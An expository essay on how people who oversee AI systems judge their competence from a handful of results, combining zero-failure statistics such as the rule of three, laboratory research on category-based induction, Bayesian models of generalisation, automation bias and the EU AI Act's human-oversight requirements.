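# How human overseers infer an AI system's competence from a handful of examples

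## What an overseer can learn from a few results

People who supervise AI systems mostly judge them from a small number of results, because a general-purpose system can take on thousands of kinds of request, too many to try, and someone has to decide early what it may do. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference for about fifty years, mostly about animals and other everyday categories, and researchers have since run experiments on how people generalise about AI.

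Suppose the manager of a lettings office spends a morning watching her firm's new AI system handle five requests. It correctly summarises a tenant's complaint, translates a letter from Polish, drafts a polite refusal, totals a contractor's invoice and explains a clause about notice periods. By the afternoon she has to tell her staff which jobs they can hand over to it, which they must check and which they must keep away from it. She hasn't seen it do one of the jobs on her list, which is to work out how much deposit to return when a tenancy ended mid-month after two rent changes.

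She is an overseer, meaning anyone who decides, partly from results they have seen, what an AI system may do or how closely to check it. A programmer who approves a coding agent's changes and a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool are also overseers. Each of the five answers is an observed result, a success or failure the overseer has seen. The deposit calculation is a target task, one whose outcome she must predict without having seen the system do it.

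### The inference as an argument

Her reasoning has a simple form:

- The system succeeded at summarising the complaint.
- The system succeeded at totalling the invoice.
- So it will succeed at working out the deposit.

The observed results are the premises, and the conclusion is about the target task. The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, since both could be true and the system could still get the deposit wrong. Any strength the argument has comes from how the tasks relate to one another. With the same evidence, the argument looks much stronger if the target task is totalling another invoice, but weak if it is advising on an eviction.

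Laboratory studies have found three regularities in how people generalise from examples. People extend a property more readily to cases that resemble the ones they have seen (similarity), so after seeing a correct invoice, the manager is more confident about the next invoice than about an eviction. They generalise further from a typical member of a category than from an unusual one (typicality), so an ordinary complaint counts for more than a complaint in verse. They also generalise further from examples that differ from one another (diversity), so a complaint and an invoice together count for more than two complaints.

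None of these habits is obviously foolish, but they may not suit AI systems, whose errors often don't follow human difficulty, the share of people who fail a task. If 30 of every 100 lettings staff get the deposit wrong, its human difficulty is 30% for that group, though it may differ for another. After years of training juniors, the manager can judge human difficulty well, and she can safely assume that a junior who can work out the deposit can also total an invoice. According to the Inframethodology blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people go wrong when they reason this way about machines. One sophisticated performance by a person is good evidence that the person can do many other sophisticated things, but Brooks denies that the same holds for a machine.

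### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system did on one occasion, while competence is how reliably it succeeds across a stated range of tasks. Stating the range matters because a system may be very competent at totalling one-page invoices but much less competent at arithmetic in general.

The distinction between competence and performance goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and cognitive scientists usually give it a richer meaning. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) treats competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance as observable behaviour. The office manager cannot see this internal knowledge and does not need to for her job. She needs something closer to the definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system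 has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

A single result can make a system look more or less competent than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs, only because she did not understand the wording of the question. A language model can likewise fail because of the prompt's format.

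Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that answers alone can make an AI model look more or less competent than it is. They gave three models 480 grid puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside", and asked for the rule as well as the answer. In one puzzle the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colour codes, sorted them by number and took the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour. Anyone who saw only the answer would have thought the model had found the intended rule. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles as text but about 6% as pictures, while people solved 73% as pictures. Yet a substantial share of the models' rules for the pictures did capture the intended idea, so their scores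 understated how often they had found it. These 2025 scores are out of date, but a right answer can still come from a rule that will not work next time.

The manager also can't tell whether the system added up the lines on her invoice or copied a total the contractor had printed at the foot of the page. If she concludes that it can total invoices, she is already generalising from what she saw.

### How little a clean run proves

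Suppose an overseer lists every request her office will send an AI system this year, has a computer pick five at random, and scores the answers without error. This is a better test than most overseers ever run. Because the five requests were picked at random, she doesn't need to judge which tasks resemble each other.

Let *p* be the share of all those requests that the system would fail. A randomly chosen request succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The question is how large *p* could be before a clean run would be a real surprise. Statisticians conventionally draw that line at a chance of one in twenty, which gives

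(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system passes all five trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 45%. A system that fails at 45% of the office's tasks still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing all five. Twenty trials without a failure lower the bound to 14%. To get it below 5%, the overseer needs 59 trials without a failure, because the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 0.95 is 58.4.

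| Trials, no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% bound) | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |

The shortcut in the last column is the "rule of three". The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting operations without a single death or complication. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, since it overshoots badly in small samples, as the table shows for five trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety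 tests of AI models and calculates that it takes 299 prompts without a harmful response to support a harm rate below 1%.

A failure among the examples does not make the estimate much more precise. If the system gets four right and one wrong, the same 5% standard rules out only failure rates above about 66% or below about 1%.

When results are few and failure rates are modest, a single failure shifts opinion more than a clean run does. Suppose a manager is unsure whether the system fails one request in ten or one in twenty. Five successes multiply the odds of the higher rate by (0.90/0.95)⁵, or 0.76. One failure among the five multiplies them by 1.6, which is a larger change. Kaur shows that the ordering depends on the failure rates in question and the size of the test. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1% under the worse hypothesis, no failures is stronger evidence than one failure, because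 that rate would be expected to produce several.

The 45% is only an upper limit on the failure rate, and hardly anyone would guess that a commercial system fails that often. To get an estimate, the manager has to include a belief she held before the first trial, and after five trials the estimate still depends mostly on that belief. If she began by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, she should now put the chance of failure on the next random request at 1 in 7. If she began with the Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" starting point that puts more weight on very good and very bad systems, she should put it at 1 in 12. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that such choices matter a great deal when no failures have been observed. After ten trials without a failure, the 95th percentile of the resulting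 belief about the failure rate can be anywhere from near zero to 24%, depending on which neutral prior one picks.

It is sensible to combine a few results with what one already knows. In one example, doctors have given a new contrast agent for X-rays to 167 patients with no serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a starting belief built around that figure lowers the estimated risk for the next patient to 0.022%. This lower estimate depends on the judgement that the old agent is a fair guide to the new one. An overseer with only five results depends even more on such judgements.

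Using the ceiling can also be the less cautious choice. One of the three authors had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a metabolic disorder after the screening programme had returned some 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came to 1.8% with the rule-of-three ceiling as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% with the authors' best estimate of that rate. An office that used the ceiling for its AI system's rate of false fraud alarms would likewise be too quick to dismiss a true one.

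Even a perfectly random sample has two further limits. First, the bound holds when the overseer fixes the number of trials in advance. Someone who looks after every result and stops once the record seems good enough needs a stricter method. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) provide one for developers in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their procedure bounds the chance that the next task will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the bound stays valid whenever the developer stops. The basic version needs test tasks drawn independently from those in actual use, though they extend it to cases where the test tasks come from a different mix. Second, *p* is an average over the whole year's work, so a failure rate of 4% could mean scattered slips or that the system gets every deposit wrong.

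### Why overseers lean on assumptions about tasks

In practice, overseers almost never see a random sample of a system's results. They see whatever happened to come up, or what a salesman chose to demonstrate. Kaur lists three requirements for inferring performance in real use from test results: enough trials, test items that represent real use, and success that reflects something more general than those particular items. Five convenient examples meet none of these requirements, and the formula above addresses only the first.

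Yet the manager has to decide by the afternoon, and she can do so because she has a belief about which tasks go together. Suppose she thinks that the office's work falls into six families, and that the system can do either every task in a family or none of them. Five successes from five different families would then show her that the system can do everything in those five, leaving only the sixth in doubt. Without that belief, even 59 successes in 59 random trials would only let her conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Her conclusion from the five successes therefore depends almost entirely on her assumption, which they barely test.

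Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that even a formal test score is an inference that presupposes a theory of capability. Reporting a plain average, for example, treats every question as equally informative and every error as random noise. They think this is somewhat reasonable for people but wrong for current AI systems, whose success can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question or the surrounding context. On that view, even treating a task as "another invoice" involves guessing that it is similar to the earlier ones, since a colleague may word the request differently.

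Some overseers choose their own tests, which should help. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes participants who tried out an AI partner on moves with a seemingly obvious answer, hoping to learn what to hand over later. Obvious cases are easy to score but may reveal little. In Kaur's analysis, a test provides evidence only to the extent that a good system and a poor one would perform differently on it. If both would get the obvious move right, a success doesn't help the overseer tell which kind she has, though the test would still expose a system that is plainly broken.

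A few good results can quickly lead people to supervise a system less closely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite research in which untrained drivers came to misunderstand or misuse driver-assistance systems after only a few encounters. They also recount that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. Within weeks another driver, who had been watching a film, died when Autopilot failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky. This is only one anecdote and one crash, but McNeill's uneventful drives gave him no evidence of how Autopilot would handle that situation.

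### A legal duty to understand the system

European law will soon require that overseers be able to make these judgements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard it in any particular situation, and stop the system.

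The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Its preamble gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

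The European Commission's *Article 26* text places a related duty on organisations that use these systems, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many results an overseer should see or how she should choose them. A personnel officer with a screening system must use the provider's instructions, some training and the cases she has seen to judge how it will treat the next applicant.

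## Laboratory studies of how people generalise from examples

People who predict an AI system's next result from a few earlier ones also draw on their other knowledge of the work and of computers. Psychologists who wanted to study the step from example to prediction had to exclude this kind of knowledge, and most did so by using made-up facts about familiar animals. For example, a student might learn that robins have "property X12" and be asked whether sparrows have it too. The student knows nothing about the property, so the answer has to come from beliefs about robins and sparrows. Psychologists call such a property "blank", and they call the field category-based induction because participants extend a property from some members of a category to others.

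Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, reviewed 25 years of this work and listed eight results for testing any theory. The first five are the effects of similarity, typicality and diversity, and the findings that people generalise further when they have seen more examples and when the category they are generalising to seems uniform. The other three concern the property being generalised. People draw different inferences about different properties, they extend some properties widely and others hardly at all, and the kind of similarity they attend to depends on the property.

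### Generalising from one example

Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, reported three experiments with 404 undergraduates. He asked them to imagine a small island on which every member of one species had a new contagious disease, and to estimate what proportion of each of the other species would have it. When the sick animals were rabbits, the students gave higher estimates for dogs than for bears, which is the similarity effect. They also gave higher estimates for other birds when the disease had started among bluejays than when it had started among geese, which is the typicality effect, because bluejays are more typical birds.

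A typical bird also resembles more birds, so the apparent effect of an example's typicality might have been due to similarity. Rips placed the animals on a map in which similar ones lay close together, and measured typicality by how near an animal lay to the point for "bird" or "mammal". He then included both similarity and typicality in a regression and found that each had a separate effect. The target animal's typicality had no effect. In 2000 Heit knew of no study that had found otherwise, but Hampton and Cannon (2004) later reported such an effect in *Category-based induction*.

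It is still uncertain whether typicality affects generalisation separately from similarity. Real animals have so many features that it is hard to hold their similarity constant. In a later test with drawings of rockets, a typical rocket and an odd one each shared three visible parts with the target, and people showed no preference for generalising from the typical one.

"Typical" can also mean either the average member of a category or the ideal one. Rein, Goldwater and Markman examined this distinction in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* A thesis on the same distinction, *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction*, found that people generalise further from the average member, even in categories that the ideal member represents best. For the lettings manager, the ideal complaint might be a clear, dated letter and the average one a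 rambling email. If the finding carries over to office tasks, she should generalise further from a good summary of the email than from an equally good summary of the letter.

Rips's students generalised to named species, whereas Nisbett, Krantz, Jepson and Kunda (1983), whose study Heit describes, asked students about whole groups. They found that people generalise further from a few examples when they think the group is uniform. The students imagined an island where explorers had seen one, three or twenty members of the Barratos tribe, all of them obese, and estimated how many Barratos were obese. They concluded little about the tribe from one obese member. But when they heard that one sample of a new substance, floridium, conducted electricity, they concluded that nearly all floridium did. Their estimates were so high after one sample that further samples could hardly raise them. They also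 generalised much further about the tribe's skin colour than about its obesity.

None of the students had any experience of floridium or the Barratos, so they must have relied on broader beliefs, such as that samples of a substance behave alike and that people vary in weight. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such beliefs overhypotheses. A manager who assumes that a system's translations are all alike in quality, as these students assumed samples of floridium were alike, will trust it with every letter after seeing one good one, and ten more good letters will barely increase her trust.

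### Generalising from several examples

More examples usually strengthen an inference, but people don't simply add them up. In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) gave people arguments about blank properties, such as needing vitamin K for the liver to work. People thought that hippos and hamsters together made a better case that all mammals have the property than hippos and rhinos did, which is known as the diversity effect.

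People also look for diverse evidence when they can choose what to test. In an experiment by López (1995) that Heit recounts, students knew that lions had some property and wanted to find out whether all mammals had it. They could test one more animal, and they consistently preferred goats to leopards. Similarly, if an AI system has just summarised a complaint well and its overseer has time for one more trial, giving it an invoice to summarise would be the equivalent of testing a goat.

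The tendency to generalise from different examples to a whole category seems to depend partly on having a developed idea of that category. Susan Carey told adults and six-year-olds that dogs and bees shared a biological property. The adults extended it to animals in general, including birds and worms, while the children extended it only to creatures similar to dogs or bees, such as other mammals and insects.

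Osherson and colleagues catalogued thirteen regularities. Several are the effects of similarity, typicality, number and diversity, some of which are counted twice because they appear for both general conclusions ("all birds") and specific ones ("sparrows"). People also prefer a narrow conclusion to a broad one, and find the step from robins to geese more convincing than the reverse. In some cases an extra example weakens an argument, and in others people make a logical error. The last two regularities are limiting cases, in which the argument is perfectly strong because the conclusion repeats a premise or falls under it.

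### The similarity-coverage model

To explain all thirteen, Osherson and colleagues proposed that people combine two quantities:

strength = α × (similarity of the examples to the conclusion) + (1 − α) × (coverage)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. For a specific conclusion, the similarity term is the similarity between the conclusion and the closest example, so a second, more distant example adds nothing to this term. To find the coverage, a person thinks of the narrowest category that contains everything in the argument, takes each member's similarity to its closest example, and averages these similarities.

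Suppose the only mammals are horses, cows, mice and squirrels. Horses and cows have a similarity of 0.9, as do mice and squirrels. Any large animal has a similarity of 0.3 to any small one, and every animal has a similarity of 1 to itself. The table gives each animal's similarity to the closest example, with the average at the end.

| Examples | Horse | Cow | Mouse | Squirrel | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
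| Horse | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.625 |
| Horse and cow | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Horse and mouse | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Adding a cow to a horse raises the coverage by only 0.025, but adding a mouse raises it by 0.325. When the conclusion is about all mammals, the similarity and coverage parts are equal, so the strength is 0.65 for horse and cow and 0.95 for horse and mouse. If the conclusion is about squirrels and α is 0.5, horse and cow give ½(0.3) + ½(0.65), or about 0.48, while horse and mouse give ½(0.9) + ½(0.95), or about 0.93. If the large animals stood for letters and the small ones for calculations, the manager, having seen one letter, would learn much more from a calculation than from a second letter.

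Coverage also explains why an argument's strength depends on its direction. Suppose a robin has a similarity of 0.9 to a sparrow, 0.8 to a bluejay and 0.2 to an ostrich, and the ostrich has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the other three. The robin's coverage of the four birds is then 0.725, and the ostrich's is 0.4. If similarity and coverage are weighted equally, the argument from robins to ostriches has a strength of 0.46 and the reverse argument only 0.30, even though the similarity is the same in both directions.

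In the model, an extra example can weaken an inference. People thought bees were more likely to need magnesium to reproduce when told that flies do than when told that both flies and orangutans do. According to the model, flies and bees bring to mind the category of insects, which flies cover well. Adding orangutans widens the category to animals, most of which resemble neither flies nor orangutans. If the similarity of flies to bees is 0.8 and coverage falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the strength of the inference falls from 0.75 to 0.60. A manager who reasoned this way might become less sure that an AI system will handle the next invoice correctly after hearing that it also writes good limericks, even though this is no evidence against its arithmetic.

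There is some doubt about how often people think of a covering category. A hundred students at a British university rated the more diverse pair of examples as stronger in 58% of cases when the conclusion was about all mammals, but in 46%, no better than chance, when it was about a single species, such as foxes. In the second case, the students had to think of the category "mammals" themselves. An overseer who asks whether the system can work out one tenant's deposit must also think of the broader category herself, so the diversity of her examples may influence her less than if she asked whether the system was good at office work.

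### A model without categories

Steven Sloman (1993) showed that much of this can be explained without coverage. In his feature-based model, as Heit describes it, a category is only a set of features. Learning that horses have a property strengthens the links between that property and the features of horses in a simple neural network. The model's judgement of whether squirrels have the property then depends on how strongly the features of squirrels activate it.

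Roughly, an argument is strong if its examples together have most of the target's features. Suppose squirrels have ten features. Horses and cows share the same three of these, and mice share those three plus five more. Horses and cows together then cover three of the ten features, while horses and mice cover eight. Diverse examples usually make a stronger argument because they link more features to the property, and people don't need to think of the category "mammals" for this to happen.

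Each model can explain results that the other cannot. In Sloman's original version, an extra example can never weaken an argument, so the model can't explain the orangutan example. It also predicts no separate effect of typicality when the conclusion is about a single species, but Rips found one. However, Sloman found that most people preferred an argument about weasels based on foxes and deer to one based on foxes and rhinos, even though foxes and rhinos are the more diverse pair. His model can explain this because rhinos share so few features with weasels.

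The difference between the two accounts has little practical importance for an overseer. Under both, people judge a new task by its resemblance to tasks they have seen, and a second example of the same kind adds little to the first.

### Errors of logic

The best-known error is the inclusion fallacy. People who learn that robins secrete uric acid crystals are more convinced that all birds do than that ostriches do. But ostriches are birds, so the claim about ostriches must be at least as probable as the claim about all birds. The four-bird example above reproduces the mistake, with a strength of 0.725 for all birds and 0.46 for ostriches. The word "bird" makes people think of something like a robin, which an ostrich does not much resemble.

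*The inverse conjunction fallacy* (2006) reports that people often believed a general statement without believing a more specific one that followed from it. When they believed both, they tended to be more confident of the general one.

The manager of the lettings office would make the equivalent error if she felt more confident that the system could handle all the firm's letters than that it could handle an eviction notice, which is one of those letters. If she then wrote a rule allowing the system to draft "correspondence", she would be permitting it to draft eviction notices, which she would have refused if anyone had asked about them specifically.

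Sloman found that similarity affects how people judge even logically certain arguments. People rated "all animals have it, so all mammals do" as stronger than the same argument about reptiles, and they thought a fact about all birds supported a conclusion about sparrows better than a fact about all animals did. These errors largely went away when he spelled out the missing step, for example by stating that all sparrows are animals. This suggests that the manager could easily guard against such errors by listing the unusual members of a category before she approves it.

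### People who don't use diversity

Most participants in these studies were American students, and people who know the subject better often reason differently. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes a comparison between students in Michigan and the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who depend on local plants and animals for their living. Each person was told that one pair of local mammals had one new disease and another pair had a different new disease. They then chose which disease was more likely to affect all the mammals in the area. The students chose the disease of the more diverse pair 96% of the time, and the Itza' only 38%.

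The Itza' thought about how diseases spread, and might say that two very different animals were unlikely to catch the same disease, or that two similar species living in different habitats would spread it further. Culture alone can't explain the result, because American tree experts didn't reliably favor the diverse pair either, and 56% of the experts' explanations mentioned causes or ecology. The Itza' were also familiar with the idea of diverse evidence. Heit reports that when they imagined buying several bags of corn, they tended to prefer checking one cob from each of two bags to checking two cobs from the same bag.

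*A Relevance Theory of Induction*, by Medin, Coley and colleagues, describes a tree expert who expected a disease of river birches to affect all trees, because river birches catch diseases so easily. He then expected a disease of gingkos to affect all trees, because gingkos are so resistant that anything able to infect one must be powerful. He worried that he was contradicting himself, but Medin and colleagues point out that he wasn't, since he used whatever he knew about each tree that was relevant to disease.

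Experts reason from causes about some properties and from similarity about others. In a study by Coley and colleagues on reasoning about marine animals, commercial fishermen extended an unspecified property from one species to similar ones. When the property was a disease, they extended it to the species' predators but not to its prey. Students, who knew less about the food chain, relied on similarity in both cases.

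Reasoning from specialist knowledge also takes time. Coley and colleagues asked musicians and non-musicians to rate the strength of arguments about composers on a scale from 1 to 7. With time to think, non-musicians gave an average of 4.45 to arguments that general similarity made strong and 2.80 to those it made weak. Musicians with time to think did not reliably distinguish the two kinds, apparently because they were considering particular points of technique. A second group of musicians, who were under time pressure, relied on similarity and gave averages of 4.24 and 3.02. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a knowledgeable overseer with a queue of results to approve may reason much as a novice would.

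The Itza' and the fishermen knew how disease spreads, so they could tell when similarity was irrelevant. The lettings manager knows why juniors make mistakes, but not why the AI system does.

### Does other knowledge refute the diversity effect?

Medin and colleagues argued that students reason this way too when they know something about the animals. On their theory, people ask why someone has given them these examples and look for whatever makes the examples relevant. To test this, they had 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium rate arguments from 1 to 9.

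In some of the arguments, the more diverse pair was also causally linked. Horses and grass are a diverse pair, but horses eat grass and might pick up something from it that other living things would not share. The less diverse pairs in this set received higher ratings, averaging 4.10 against 3.89. In other arguments, the more diverse pair had a striking property in common. Penguins and polar bears were weaker evidence about giraffes than penguins and frogs were, presumably because they made people think of something to do with the cold. The less diverse pairs in this set averaged 4.70 and the more diverse pairs 4.37. Both differences are small, and only six of the nine items in each set went in the predicted direction.

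Extra examples of the same kind had a larger effect. People were more willing to extend a property from brown bears to buffalo than from brown, polar and grizzly bears to buffalo. Across such items, the single example averaged 5.17 and the longer list 4.63, probably because people who see three bears infer that the property is specific to bears. Likewise, after three correct translations the manager might think of the system as a translator and be less confident that it can handle invoices than after one. Medin and colleagues predicted that adding an example causally linked to the first would also weaken an argument, such as adding mosquitoes to humans when the conclusion was about oaks, but people rated the longer list stronger.

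Defenders of the diversity principle replied that much of this evidence was consistent with it. When students in Britain rated the same pairs for similarity, they judged penguins and polar bears to be more alike than penguins and eagles, so the principle correctly predicts that penguins and polar bears make the weaker argument. Across thirteen pairs, the correlation between the similarity of two animals and the strength of the argument they made about all animals was −0.86. This reply does not explain the causal exceptions, but the defenders say that in those cases other knowledge overrides the principle without refuting it.

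The Itza' results seem best explained by other knowledge overriding diversity, since the same people ignored diversity when they thought about disease and used it when they thought about corn. Medin and colleagues noticed a risk in this explanation. If every failure of a similarity model counts as interference from other knowledge, then the model applies only where it happens to work. The useful point for an overseer is that people use diversity by default when they know nothing more specific, and many overseers know very little about how an AI system produces its answers.

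### Examples that lack the property

An overseer also sees failures, which the classic experiments barely address. In the standard design every example has the property, and the similarity-coverage formula has no term for an example that lacks it. None of the eight results on Heit's list concerns a negative example, although he opens his review with one. He points out that someone whose house has just been burgled has also had many evenings without a break-in, and those evenings seem to be evidence too.

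A few studies of children come close to the overseer's situation. In one that Heit describes, infants between nine and fourteen months old learned that a toy can wailed when squeezed. They then played longer with a similar can that stayed silent, which suggests that the silence surprised them. In another, young children who learned a fact about a collie extended it to other dogs. But once they had heard that one breed finds birds and a different breed pulls sleds, they applied a fact about a third breed only to that breed. They had learned from the first two breeds how far facts of that kind extend. A manager who sees the system succeed with short invoices and fail with long ones could likewise learn that length matters, and apply that lesson to leases.

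How far a single failure should shift an overseer's view depends on what she expected. In an example from Heit, a new property has a 70% chance of belonging to both cows and sheep, a 5% chance of belonging to cows only, 5% to sheep only and 20% to neither. The chance that sheep have it is therefore 75%, which rises to 93% if cows turn out to have it. Heit doesn't calculate the negative case, but on the same figures, finding that cows lack the property would lower the chance for sheep to 20%. The failure has the larger effect because success was already expected.

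Failures may not generalise in the same way as successes. Similarity alone would suggest that a system that has succeeded with the horse and failed with the mouse will probably fail with the squirrel, but the cause of the failure may matter too. Sloman found that people thought it a strong argument that if many ex-convicts work as bodyguards then many war veterans do, because the same toughness would explain both. They found the argument weaker when the property was being unemployed, since the two groups might be out of work for different reasons. Two wrong answers may also have different causes. One might come from a smudged scan, which matters only for that page, and another from a misreading of dates, which would affect every tenancy the office has. The manager needs some idea of the cause before she can judge how widely a failure applies.

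### Which similarity people use

Heit and Rubinstein (1994) showed that people use different kinds of similarity to generalise different properties. People extended an unfamiliar anatomical property, such as a liver with two chambers, more readily from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks. But they extended a preference for feeding at night more readily from tigers to hawks than from chickens to hawks, because tigers and hawks both hunt.

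People group a bagel with other breads when they are thinking about biochemistry, but with other breakfast foods when they are thinking about when to eat it. Even four-year-olds make such distinctions. When told that a pair of glass scissors was used for partitioning, they extended the fact to metal scissors, but when told that the glass scissors would fracture in very cold water, they extended that fact to a glass bottle.

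In one case, people found the less similar example more convincing. They more readily accepted that German shepherds can bite through barbed wire when they heard that poodles can than when they heard that Dobermans can, though Dobermans are much more like German shepherds. If a poodle is strong enough, a German shepherd surely is. Smith, Shafir and Osherson (1993) suggested that people consider the qualities the property requires, here size and strength, and that a surprising success lowers their estimate of how much is needed. Heit notes that diversity could also explain the result, if people already assume that some other fierce breed can do it and the poodle then widens the range of examples.

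Of these properties, being able to bite through wire is the most like "the system gets it right", because an animal either can do it or can't. An overseer who treats the two alike will think less about a task's topic and more about its difficulty. She will assume an ability model, in which success depends on how a single level of ability compares with a single level of difficulty. She will then treat a correct answer on a hard task as strong evidence, as the poodle was, and expect the system to succeed at everything easier.

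That works for dogs because getting through the wire takes strength. It is much less clear what the lettings system needs to get a deposit right. The calculation resembles the invoice in its arithmetic and the notice-period clause in its legal rules, and the juniors find it harder than either. The system's mistakes might follow one of those resemblances, or they might depend on something the manager would never think to compare, such as the order in which the rent changes appear on the page. The animal experiments can't show which similarity she should use, because that depends on what makes the system go wrong.

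## Probability models of when these habits are sound

Whether people are right to generalise as they do depends on which cases really go together and on how the examples reached them. Probability theory makes both conditions exact. Suppose again that the only animals are horses, cows, mice and squirrels, and that some of them have an unfamiliar property. Each animal either has it or lacks it, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible lists of the animals that have it. Each list is a hypothesis. A Bayesian reasoner (the name comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman) starts with a probability for every hypothesis, known as the prior, and revises it with one rule:

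P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) P(h′)

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *x* is the evidence. P(x | h), the likelihood, is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The sum at the bottom runs over all the hypotheses and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To find the chance that squirrels have the property, the reasoner adds the new probabilities of all the lists that include squirrels.

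### What the prior has to contain

The rule alone gives no reason to expect similar animals to share a property. Suppose someone gives all 16 lists the same probability and then learns that horses, cows and mice have the property. Two lists remain, one with squirrels and one without, and they are still equally likely, so the chance that squirrels have the property is still 50%. However many animals this person checked, the chance for the next one would stay at 50%.

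To learn anything about unseen cases, a reasoner needs a prior that favours some lists of which cases have a property over others. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, give an example with four animals: cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys. Their prior gives 20% each to "all four have it" and "none has it", 8% each to "only the two cats" and "only the two primates", and less to each list that splits a pair. Before any evidence, each animal has a 50% chance of having the property. If cheetahs turn out to have it and monkeys to lack it, four lists remain, and the chance rises to 68% for lions and falls to 32% for gorillas. In this model, unlike in the similarity-coverage model, a failure counts as evidence just as a success does.

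In a model that Heit published in 1998, people form such a prior by recalling familiar properties and counting how many follow each pattern. The 70% chance that cows and sheep share a new property, for example, could come from remembering 20 properties of farm animals, 14 of which belong to both.

The model produces the main laboratory effects without a separate rule for each. Hedgehogs have many peculiarities, so a new fact about them may well be true only of hedgehogs. A new fact about a typical animal is more likely to hold for other animals, because typical animals share most of their features with others. A property shared by cows and horses may hold only for large farm animals, but hardly any property is limited to cows and hedgehogs, so one that they share probably belongs to mammals generally.

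It also explains why people generalised so much further about floridium, the made-up substance, than about the weight of the imaginary Barratos tribe. If samples of a substance behave alike, then either all floridium conducts electricity or none does, and one sample shows which. For the Barratos, someone might think the share who are obese is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 0 to 100. Meeting one obese member rules out 0% and makes higher percentages more likely, but the probability that all of them are obese is still only about 2%.

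A lettings manager may have little experience with AI systems. If she draws on her experience with junior staff instead, she will recall that people who explain a notice-period clause well can usually work out a deposit too. Her prior will describe juniors accurately. Applying Bayes's rule correctly will then lead her to a confident conclusion about the AI system, even though her prior is based on people.

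Heit offered the model as an analysis of what would be reasonable under certain assumptions, and noted that nobody had yet tested it properly against data. It has trouble explaining the inclusion fallacy, because no single prior can make "all birds have it" more probable than "ostriches have it". Kemp and Tenenbaum tested their models against people's ratings, and report that each was either the only model available for its kind of property or competitive with the best. They call the resulting probabilities "normatively correct" if the reasoner has the right prior and knows how the examples arose.

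### How the examples were chosen

The second condition matters most when the examples are alike. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "only horses and cows have the property" and "all four animals have the property", and they start out equally likely. Someone then learns that horses and cows have it.

In one version, a teacher has a list of the animals that have the property and draws from it twice at random, with repeats allowed. If the list holds only horses and cows, the chance of drawing first a horse and then a cow is ½ × ½, or ¼. If it holds all four animals, the chance is ¼ × ¼, or 1/16. The evidence is therefore four times as probable under the narrow hypothesis. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that all four animals have the property is now 20%.

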